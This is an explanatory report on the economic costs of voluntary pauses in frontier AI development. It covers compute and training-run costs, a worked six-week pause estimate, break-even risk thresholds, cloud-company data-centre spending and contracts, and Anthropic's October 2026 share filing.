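# Economic constraints on voluntary pauses in frontier AI development

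## What a pause is and what it costs a company

A voluntary pause is a company's decision to stop or postpone the training, internal use or release of its frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models when no law requires it to. Frontier models are among the most capable in existence at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each paused part of their work in 2026. A pause costs money because the company keeps paying for computing equipment while it holds back a product that customers would have bought. The cost affects how long a company is willing to pause and how serious a danger has to look before it pauses at all.

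### How a frontier AI company works

A frontier AI company needs compute, which means specialised chips and time on them. It buys the chips or rents them from cloud companies, which build data centres for this. It uses the compute for months to train a model, then sells access to it. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute, often on the same chips. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A company spends much of the money before the model brings any in. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, spoke of "a really big upfront cost" in an interview that R&D World quoted in June 2026.

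A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, though more compute in pretraining still helps.

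The computation that produces or improves a model is a training run. To estimate what one costs, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, work out how many chip-hours the run needs and multiply by the price of a chip-hour:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Suppose a hypothetical run needs 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and uses chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure Denain and Wu use for the H800. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, both within their assumed ranges, the run would need about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million. Utilisation is lower during reinforcement learning, so the same number of operations costs more at that stage.

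The most expensive training runs to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026, shows a roughly tenfold rise since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates are uncertain. They cover energy and the price of the hardware spread over its life, but not staff. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that R&D staff made up 29–49% of the full cost of developing a model, and it expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

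The final training run accounts for a small part of what a developer spends on creating a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Final runs accounted for 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they suggest that a company that postpones one large run and continues its experiments would still use most of its research compute.

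### What a company can pause

A company can pause pretraining, reinforcement learning, internal use or release, and the losses differ in kind and in timing.

Pausing pretraining delays the next generation of models. Existing products stay on sale, so the company doesn't lose revenue until months later, when the new model would have launched. In late 2026, Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January while smaller research projects continued, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

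A pause in reinforcement learning delays a model that already exists in rough form and is closer to sale. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on customer-facing products continued.

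Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, notably to write code and help with research. Limits on internal use therefore slow research without affecting sales. Prokerala reported that Anthropic restricted internal use of one model during testing and planned to try a 14-day wait before using newly trained models that advance its capabilities to help develop stronger ones. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models. A postponed release reduces revenue soonest, because the company has already paid for training and could start selling access at once.

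A company can pause one activity and continue others, so the announcement of a pause alone leaves much unclear. StanislavKrym (2026) shared Anthropic's news on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the compute on the later stages anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a sham pause. Both may be right, because shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning would be consistent with a real delay to the next generation of models and would also make that delay cost the company little.

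*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a much broader pause. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop training that model and similar ones, hold back their release, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research. Restricting models already on the market would reduce current revenue, while delaying future training would not.

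A government can also impose a stop. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company withdrew the models from all users (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the order differed from a pause, despite looking much like one from outside, because it applied to models already released, did not stop work on the next one, and rested on an official's reading of export law instead of a rule that Anthropic had accepted beforehand.

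A company that pauses by choice also keeps the cost down, because it picks the date, lines up other work for its chips and resumes when it sees fit. That freedom makes the pause hard for others to rely on. Alaga and Schuett note that only public pressure and whistleblowing enforce a purely voluntary scheme, and they would prefer that developers sign a contract with one another, submit to a common auditor or answer to a regulator.

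### A six-week pause in figures

Economists define the cost of a decision as its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it rules out. For a company considering a pause, that alternative is to continue development. Compared with continuing, a pause has four main costs: idle compute, delayed profit, customers lost to rivals, and more expensive financing.

Suppose a hypothetical firm that pays $1 billion a week for compute stops all training and the research around it for six weeks. Its compute bill is similar to Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over $0.75 billion a week. The paused work normally uses half of the firm's compute, worth $3 billion over the six weeks. The firm finds other uses for 70% of the freed compute, and the remaining 30%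 stands idle, at a cost of $0.9 billion.

The 70% is a guess, but a firm could plausibly reach it. Chips that train models can often serve users instead, and Anthropic already schedules its training around peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). User demand also seems unlikely to run out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an informal analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the supply of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Safety work uses compute too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers plan in advance which projects will fill the gap. Moving compute from serving users to research, to catch up after a pause, may be harder. Cloud companies run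 some of the chips that serve a developer's models, and the developer may be unable to reassign those chips to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

The pause also delays profit. The firm's new model would have added $0.5 billion a week in revenue, so a six-week delay costs $3 billion in sales. Some of that revenue would have covered the expense of serving customers, so at a margin of 40% the lost profit is $1.2 billion. That margin is realistic for a young AI company. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 at 40%.

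Some customers will leave during a pause, since businesses can switch to another developer's model or to a cheaper one. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company called the risk of customers moving to cheaper models "existential". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, saw the same worry about losing customers behind that summer's pauses, with each company wanting to look careful without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable rival. If the invented firm has $60 billion in annual revenue and loses 2% of it for a year, that comes to $1.2 billion in sales and, at the same margin, $0.48 billion in profit.

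| Part of the cost | Calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Idle compute | 6 weeks × 1.0 × 50% × 30% | 0.90 |
| Delayed profit | 6 weeks × 0.5 × 40% | 1.20 |
| Lost customers | 60 × 2% × 40% × 1 year | 0.48 |
| Dearer finance | none assumed | 0.00 |
| Total | | 2.58 |

The estimate puts the added cost of finance at zero because a pause could either raise or lower it. Lenders could charge more interest to a firm that has just shown it will delay revenue, and an extra half a percentage point on $50 billion of debt would add $0.25 billion a year. Shareholders could value the firm less, so that it raises less money from each new share. But investors may also see a pause as a sign of good management. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news of its delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it is enough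 to rule out the assumption that a pause must always make finance more expensive.

The estimate for lost customers is the least certain of the remaining figures. It covers only twelve months, but customers who switch to a rival permanently will be gone for longer. If they stay away for three years, the loss from those customers rises to $1.44 billion and the total cost to $3.54 billion. In remarks quoted by StanislavKrym, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a long lead over its rivals would lose fewer customers from the same delay.

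The delayed profit could also be higher or lower. If the firm has already contracted for chips for the new model and has no other use for them, it saves nothing by not serving customers and loses nearly the whole $3 billion. But a model that launches six weeks late may stay on sale six weeks longer, in which case the firm gets much of the profit later.

The cost of idle compute depends mostly on how much work stops. Suppose the firm halts only a final pretraining run, and this run accounts for a tenth of its research compute, as in the estimate for OpenAI in 2024. That share is an average over a year, and a large run takes a bigger share while it lasts. Using the average, the pause frees $0.3 billion of compute instead of $3 billion, and the part left idle costs $0.09 billion. The total cost drops to $1.77 billion, most of it from the pause's effects in the market.

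### When the pause pays for itself

A firm can weigh the cost of a pause against the chance that the pause prevents a disaster. If the pause costs the firm C, the firm would lose L in the disaster, and the pause reduces the disaster's probability by d, then the pause is worthwhile for the firm when d × L is greater than C. The break-even reduction in probability is therefore C ÷ L.

A firm can lose at most its own value. Suppose that is $1 trillion, close to the $965 billion valuation at which Anthropic raised money in May 2026. A six-week pause that costs $2.58 billion then breaks even if it cuts the firm's chance of ruin by 2.58 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.26 percentage points. A firm that puts that chance at 10% should accept the pause if it lowers the chance to 9.74%. If the disaster would destroy only half of the firm's value, the pause has to reduce the chance of disaster by twice as much.

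This threshold is low for a firm with a great deal to lose, yet pauses are rare. One reason is that nobody can measure a quarter of a percentage point of this kind of risk. Two executives who agree on every line of the table can still disagree about d by a factor of ten. Six weeks of waiting also achieves nothing if the firm then does the same training run under the same safeguards. The firm has to use the time to improve security or testing, or to learn something that could change the decision. And a firm that pauses alone does not stop its rivals from building a model just as dangerous.

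The firm's calculation also leaves out most of the harm. A model that helps someone attack a power grid, or that escapes its developer's control, would injure people who own no shares in the company. Harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker is called an externality. Suppose the disaster would cost everyone else $9 trillion, bringing the total loss to $10 trillion. If the pause still costs $2.58 billion, society breaks even when the pause lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.026 percentage points, a tenth of the firm's threshold.

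A pause costs society a different amount than it costs the firm. Most of the $0.48 billion the firm loses when customers leave drops out, because rivals gain that business. But users wait six weeks for a better model, and some of them would have gained more from it than they paid. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) cites the "great benefits" of AI as one reason not to stop development altogether. If the wait costs users $5 billion, society's total cost is $7.1 billion and its threshold is about 0.07 points, still well below the firm's 0.26. A pause that cuts the risk by 0.1 points would then be worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the firm, so a firm that considers only its own costs and benefits would reject it.

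### Money already promised

The invented firm owes $6 billion for compute over the six weeks, but the table includes only $0.9 billion of it. The rest either pays for compute that stays in use or is a sunk cost, meaning money already spent or owed whatever the firm decides. The firm pays it with or without a pause, so it doesn't make either choice better. The same holds for an unfinished training run. If the firm has spent $300 million on a run and needs another $100 million to complete it, it should continue only if the finished model is worth the further $100 million and the risk, regardless of the $300 million already spent.

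By this reasoning, the cost of the idle chips is sunk as well. The $0.9 billion belongs in the total only as an estimate of the cost of replacing the wasted chip time when training resumes. If the firm buys no extra compute and does everything six weeks later, the table counts part of that loss twice, because it already appears as delayed profit. In that respect, the $2.58 billion total is on the high side.

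Whether a company can avoid a promised payment can depend on how long the pause lasts. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that Anthropic's share filing lists $213.8 billion of compute arrangements that are conditional or that one side can terminate, and separate agreements with SpaceX that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Once a company is allowed to give 90 days' notice, doing so at the start of a year-long pause would spare it the payments for the rest of the year, but a six-week pause would be over before the notice took effect.

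Sunk payments can still force a firm to end a pause, because it has to make them on time and in cash. Suppose that the invented firm postpones a release and loses $3 billion of expected revenue while still owing $1 billion a week for compute. With $50 billion in the bank, it could easily absorb the loss, but with $2 billion it would have to borrow in a hurry, sell shares at whatever price it could get, or break a contract. It may have to release the model even though the pause would have paid for itself several times over. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* predicted this kind of trouble at Anthropic, whose largest suppliers of compute are also among its largest investors, and described a balance sheet "with no slack".

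That was in June 2026. In August, Campbell Hutcheson, writing for Epoch AI, concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That sum is about thirty times the cost of the invented firm's pause, but it must also help pay for the compute Anthropic has promised to buy.

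## Data-centre spending by the large cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies that borrow, build and place orders years ahead to supply it. These suppliers would bear part of the loss if a long pause left their customers short of money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, an article on the summer's calls for a slowdown, describes the build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and counts the economic stakes among the main obstacles to slowing down. A stronger claim is that so much money now depends on continued growth that no pause is possible.

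### How much the companies spend

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which for these companies are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on it in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. October guidance from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, adds up to a similar figure of $720–740 billion for 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

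The table adds Oracle, a smaller cloud company that built the data centre where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model. The 2025 figures, except Oracle's, are calculated from Fitzgerald's growth rates. Oracle's quarter ended in August, and its guidance covers the financial year to May 2027.

| Company | Quarter in 2025, $ billion | Same quarter in 2026, $ billion | Guidance for 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
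| Amazon | 36 | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 24 | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 35 | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 19 | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 8.5 | 28.5 | 90–95 |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have all raised their spending guidance since January. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because other firms were late in delivering capacity it had planned to rent. The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year, barring "some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

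### Cash flow and borrowing

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four largest spenders had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. As a group, they still covered all their capital expenditure with cash from their operations.

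The companies behind that total differ widely. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell over a year from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. That shortfall is about a fifth of what Amazon plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Since it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, its operations must have brought in about $42.3 billion, or 82% of that spending. A European fine and a stock of chips for sale made the quarter look worse than usual. Meta's free cash flow was also negative. None of these companies is close to running out of money, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

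Oracle has much less financial slack than its large cloud rivals. At the end of August it owed $125 billion, and it had less cash and a lower credit rating than they did, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026). Both that report and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) put free cash flow for the quarter at minus $5.4 billion. Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion in its current financial year and plans to spend about as much on capital projects.

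Some of that money comes from customers, investors and suppliers. On the September call with analysts, summarised in Chinese by 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*, Oracle's managers said they would spend no more than $70 billion of net cash on the year's $90–95 billion. They also said that more than $30 billion of new AI contracts needed no extra capital from Oracle, because customers pay in advance or bring their own hardware. In November, Oracle raised $20 billion by selling debt and shares, then said it had all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The plan includes credit from the firms that sell Oracle its equipment (vendor financing). Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year, which begins in December 2027.

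A cloud company's debt understates how much it owes for data centres. Separate companies also borrow to build them, and this borrowing does not appear in full in the cloud companies' own accounts. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. Other investors and lenders put up the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta starts paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has promised another $152 billion for leases that have not begun and similar obligations.

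### Why the spending is hard to stop

A cloud company commits to much of its spending before a data centre opens. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments for capacity, equipment and energy over several years, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Electricity takes particular planning. Oracle is still applying for an air permit for its New Mexico site, where it wants to generate power from fuel cells, and the site's gas pipeline is behind schedule. In Wisconsin, it is working with the regulator on a grid connection. A company that decided today to build less would still receive equipment and owe for power it had already ordered.

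Once the chips arrive, they lose value. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over the years in which they expect it to be useful, which they call depreciation. Alphabet uses six years for servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter. The other 35% went into data centres, which it writes off over seven to 40 years. The weekly loss on a cluster of chips, assuming that it falls evenly and that the chips are worthless at the end, is:

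weekly loss = purchase price ÷ (useful life in years × 52)

A hypothetical $10 billion cluster with a six-year life loses about $32 million in value a week, or $192 million over a six-week pause. If better chips make it obsolete after only three years, the loss doubles to $64 million a week. Switching the cluster off saves electricity and perhaps some wear, but it still loses value as newer chips come out.

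These figures show how quickly the owner has to earn its money back, but old chips are currently holding their value much better than the accounts assume. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told analysts that every graphics processor whose contract ended in the June–August quarter had been rented out again at a price 20% above the old contract. Most of those chips were at least four years old. This is one company's account of one quarter during a shortage, but it means that an owner with idle chips could probably rent them to someone else, and would lose more than the depreciation by leaving them idle.

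The next constraint comes from lenders, who expect the rent from a data centre to repay the loan. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company set up to buy chips from Google and lease them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If the lenders charged 6% a year and wanted the principal back in equal parts over six years, the company would owe $2.1 billion in interest and $5.8 billion in principal in the first year, or about $150 million a week. It would owe this whether Anthropic used the chips for training, for serving customers or not at all. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would bear much of the loss.

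A large cloud company can cover a missed rent payment from its other business, but some newer suppliers have almost no other business. Nscale, which builds data centres, had contracts worth $103.4 billion at the end of August and revenue of $33 million in 2025. SB Energy, a developer belonging to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas. It reports a backlog of about $439 billion and expects only about $1 billion of that to become revenue within 24 months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, took these figures from the companies' filings and noted that a high ratio of orders to revenue is normal for a supplier that is still building. Such a supplier would still have little income to cover its expenses if its customers wanted to wait.

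### How much of it rests on OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the value of large computing contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tallies signed contracts from filings and company announcements. OpenAI's contracts come to $730.4 billion and Anthropic's to $671.5 billion. Microsoft, the next-largest buyer, has signed for $70.9 billion. The two companies must pay less than their totals, because the tally uses face values and includes optional amounts up to the contractual maximum.

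Oracle depends on OpenAI for about $300 billion, or about 45%, of its order book, the value of contracted work not yet counted as revenue. The order book stood at $664 billion at the end of August, and Oracle expects about half of it to become revenue within three years.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have contracts with Amazon for $248 billion. Amazon's cloud division had an order book of roughly $578 billion at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), so the two companies account for up to 43% of it. Anthropic's guaranteed minimum alone is 19%. Microsoft has contracts for $250 billion from OpenAI and at least $44.9 billion from Anthropic. These shares are approximate because contract values and order books follow different accounting rules. Even so, a supplier that lost either customer would have to replace a large part of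 its expected sales.

OpenAI's ability to pay for its computing contracts depends on future revenue growth. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, when it lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. By the end of September, sales were running at close to $50 billion a year. Investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion, which included an estimate of sales through cloud partners to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic. At the lower rate, OpenAI's computing contracts equal more than fourteen years of revenue.

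In a July presentation obtained by the Financial Times, OpenAI set out how it plans to close that gap. Stan (2026) compared the presentation with earlier plans in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure between 2026 and the end of 2030. It projects that revenue will grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but that it will still spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in over the period. This shortfall excludes part of what others have at risk, because partners finance much of the construction.

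OpenAI's plan requires revenue to grow by about 77% a year for four years. If a pause delayed that growth by six weeks, revenue in 2030 would be about $328 billion, or $22 billion below the plan. A one-year delay would reduce it to $198 billion, or $152 billion below the plan. Both calculations probably overstate the loss, since OpenAI would continue to sell its existing models and find new customers for them. OpenAI could make up for the shorter delay with a modest cut in spending or one more round of fundraising, but a one-year delay would require a new plan and new terms with its suppliers.

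### Take-or-pay terms and renegotiation

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays a minimum amount however little computing it uses. If a company commits to spending at least $10 billion with a cloud supplier and uses only $7 billion of computing, it owes the remaining $3 billion as a final payment, called a true-up. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon work this way.

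In a short pause, such a contract protects the supplier and its lenders. They receive the same money, and the AI company bears the cost of any chips it leaves idle. If the contract measures the minimum over a year or longer, the AI company may not owe a true-up, because it can use less for six weeks and more afterwards. The supplier has no financial reason to object to a pause as long as it believes the customer will be able to pay.

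Deciding to pause training would not release Anthropic from its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It can leave them only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, though it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic can leave its SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, which would cost about $3.75 billion at $1.25 billion a month. AIStockWire found that $42.4 billion of OpenAI's contracts, with the suppliers CoreWeave and Cerebras, allow partial cancellation, but there is no public record of whether the other $688 billion can be cancelled.

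A longer pause could leave an AI company unable to pay its data-centre supplier on time. The supplier could enforce the contract and perhaps push the company into bankruptcy, but it might then recover only part of the debt and get its data centres back all at once. Or they could agree to later payments, a lower minimum, a longer contract, or permission for the supplier to rent the unused chips to others. The supplier's lenders would often have a say in these changes, because they lent against the original rent. Nscale or SB Energy would find it harder than Microsoft to wait for payment.

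Companies in this industry already change their contracts often. Anthropic and Google signed their current agreement in March 2026 and were still amending it in October. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of commitments that Anthropic signed or amended after June. OpenAI's spending plans have also changed. In February it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July the figure was 43% higher, though it may cover more kinds of infrastructure.

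These changes took place while AI companies wanted more capacity, so they are weak evidence for how a supplier would treat a customer that wanted less. A company that paused alone during a chip shortage could renegotiate most easily, because the supplier could rent its chips to someone else, perhaps at a higher price. But if several AI companies slowed down together, as many safety researchers want, and left a surplus, the supplier would have nobody else to rent to and would hold its customers to the minimum.

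### Whether the build-out makes a pause impossible

The strong version of the claim doesn't fit the events of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November. These pauses lasted a few weeks and took place during the largest build-out so far, which continued through them. In late October the four largest spenders left their combined plans for the year almost unchanged and promised to spend more in 2027, and in November Oracle announced that it could fund its contract with OpenAI.

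One reason is that chips freed from training can serve customers instead, as long as demand holds up. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Oracle reported that customers were using 97.9% of its graphics processors. In such a market, whoever runs the hardware still earns money from it during a pause and can pay the lenders. A blog on technology markets, The CODEW's *Daily Tech Briefing* (2026), also argued in September that slower development of frontier models need not mean less spending on infrastructure.

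The size of this effect is less certain. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped research and development for a year, they would free up an enormous amount of capacity at once, and rental prices could fall. Part of today's demand may also come from customers who expect better models soon and who might put off new projects if they learned that the next generation was a year away. On the other hand, sales could still grow without a new model, because many businesses have barely begun to use the existing ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve economists, found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, though its evidence dates mostly from June.

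Expectations about future revenue are the more serious constraint. Cloud companies are buying equipment in 2026 based on the revenue they expect at the end of the decade. Wachter and Wachter argue that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in proportion to their investment. This claim seems too strong for Microsoft, which has profitable businesses that do not depend on frontier AI, but it describes Oracle's newer commitments fairly well. If investors came to expect a year without progress, they might refuse to refinance a supplier's debt even if all its chips were in use.

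The data-centre build-out limits how long a pause can last and how many companies can join it without new contracts, but it does little to prevent one company from stopping a training run for six weeks. It also gives suppliers a reason to resist a long slowdown in public and in private, and some suppliers own shares in the companies that would have to agree to one.

### What the boom adds to the US economy

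Governments also have a stake in the build-out, because an end to it would reduce growth and perhaps employment. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) estimated the size of that loss by using the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

Spending on data centres and their equipment is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). By the third quarter of 2026, spending above the old trend was 1.3% of GDP. But American companies import most of the equipment, and imports don't count towards US output. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes abroad, which removes about one percentage point, leaving a simulated gain of only about 0.3% of GDP, or roughly $100 billion a year.

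The rise in share prices that came with the boom adds about as much again, since people who feel richer spend more. Together the two effects raise GDP by about 0.6% and lower the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be a noticeable slowdown, but Furman writes that it would be "nothing resembling a recession".

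This estimate is for the end of the whole boom, far more than any pause so far has threatened, but it may still be too low. In *What If?*, Furman warns in notes on the same simulations that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small effects and handles financial shocks poorly. A supplier defaulting on its debts would be such a shock. The estimate also leaves out any productivity AI adds, although Carollo and colleagues found that this effect, too, appeared small so far.

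A fall in the stock market would probably worry politicians more than half a point of lost growth, because voters would notice the damage to their retirement savings much sooner. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those stocks. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

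Some parts of the economy would gain from a slower build-out. Federal Reserve economists found that demand from data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs. Furman adds that the boom arrived when the economy was already at full employment and inflation was above target, so it has kept interest rates higher than they would otherwise be. Lower rates would help housebuilders and other businesses that depend on credit, and the extra spending would partly offset the fall in data-centre spending.

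## Anthropic's share filing of October 2026

The cloud companies are building for customers whose revenue they expect to keep growing. One of those customers, Anthropic, made its accounts public on 26 October 2026, when it filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before such a sale, covers the company's finances, the rights of its owners and the risks to buyers. An update on 2 November added results for July to September. The accounts suggest that Anthropic could afford a pause of several weeks, but that it has signed contracts based on years of further growth.

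### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and the increase in dollars fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

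In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) blames much of the slowdown on the models. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip. If he is right about the models, a few months with a weaker product were enough to slow sales, which gives a company an obvious reason not to postpone its next release.

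About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

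So far, customers have mostly used this freedom to buy more, although the same contracts would let them cut their spending just as fast. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each spent more than $10 million.

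### Two kinds of loss

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

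Epoch AI estimates that the short-term contracts accounted for roughly half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. A company that paused and expected to need less compute for several months could save money by letting some of these contracts expire. It might struggle to get the capacity back during a chip shortage, so it would probably do this only for a long pause.

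The net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and, according to Fortune, another $23.3 billion in the third quarter. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million and can exchange the loan for shares worth $100 million at the time. If those shares triple in value, the company may have to record a debt of $300 million and a loss of $200 million, although it has paid nothing. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the company could afford to pause.

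The cost of serving customers matters more. Kahn puts it at $2.4 billion in the first half, or about 15% of revenue, which would leave a gross margin of about 85%, compared with 40% in 2025. A higher margin makes the business healthier, but it also means the firm loses more profit on each delayed sale. If the invented firm with the six-week pause had a margin of 85% instead of 40%, its pause would cost about $4.5 billion instead of $2.58 billion. To break even, the pause would then have to reduce the firm's chance of ruin by 0.45 percentage points.

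### Commitments that run to 2045

On 2 November, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. The yearly averages in the table are based on the payment dates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Commitments, $ billion | Average per year, $ billion |
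|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

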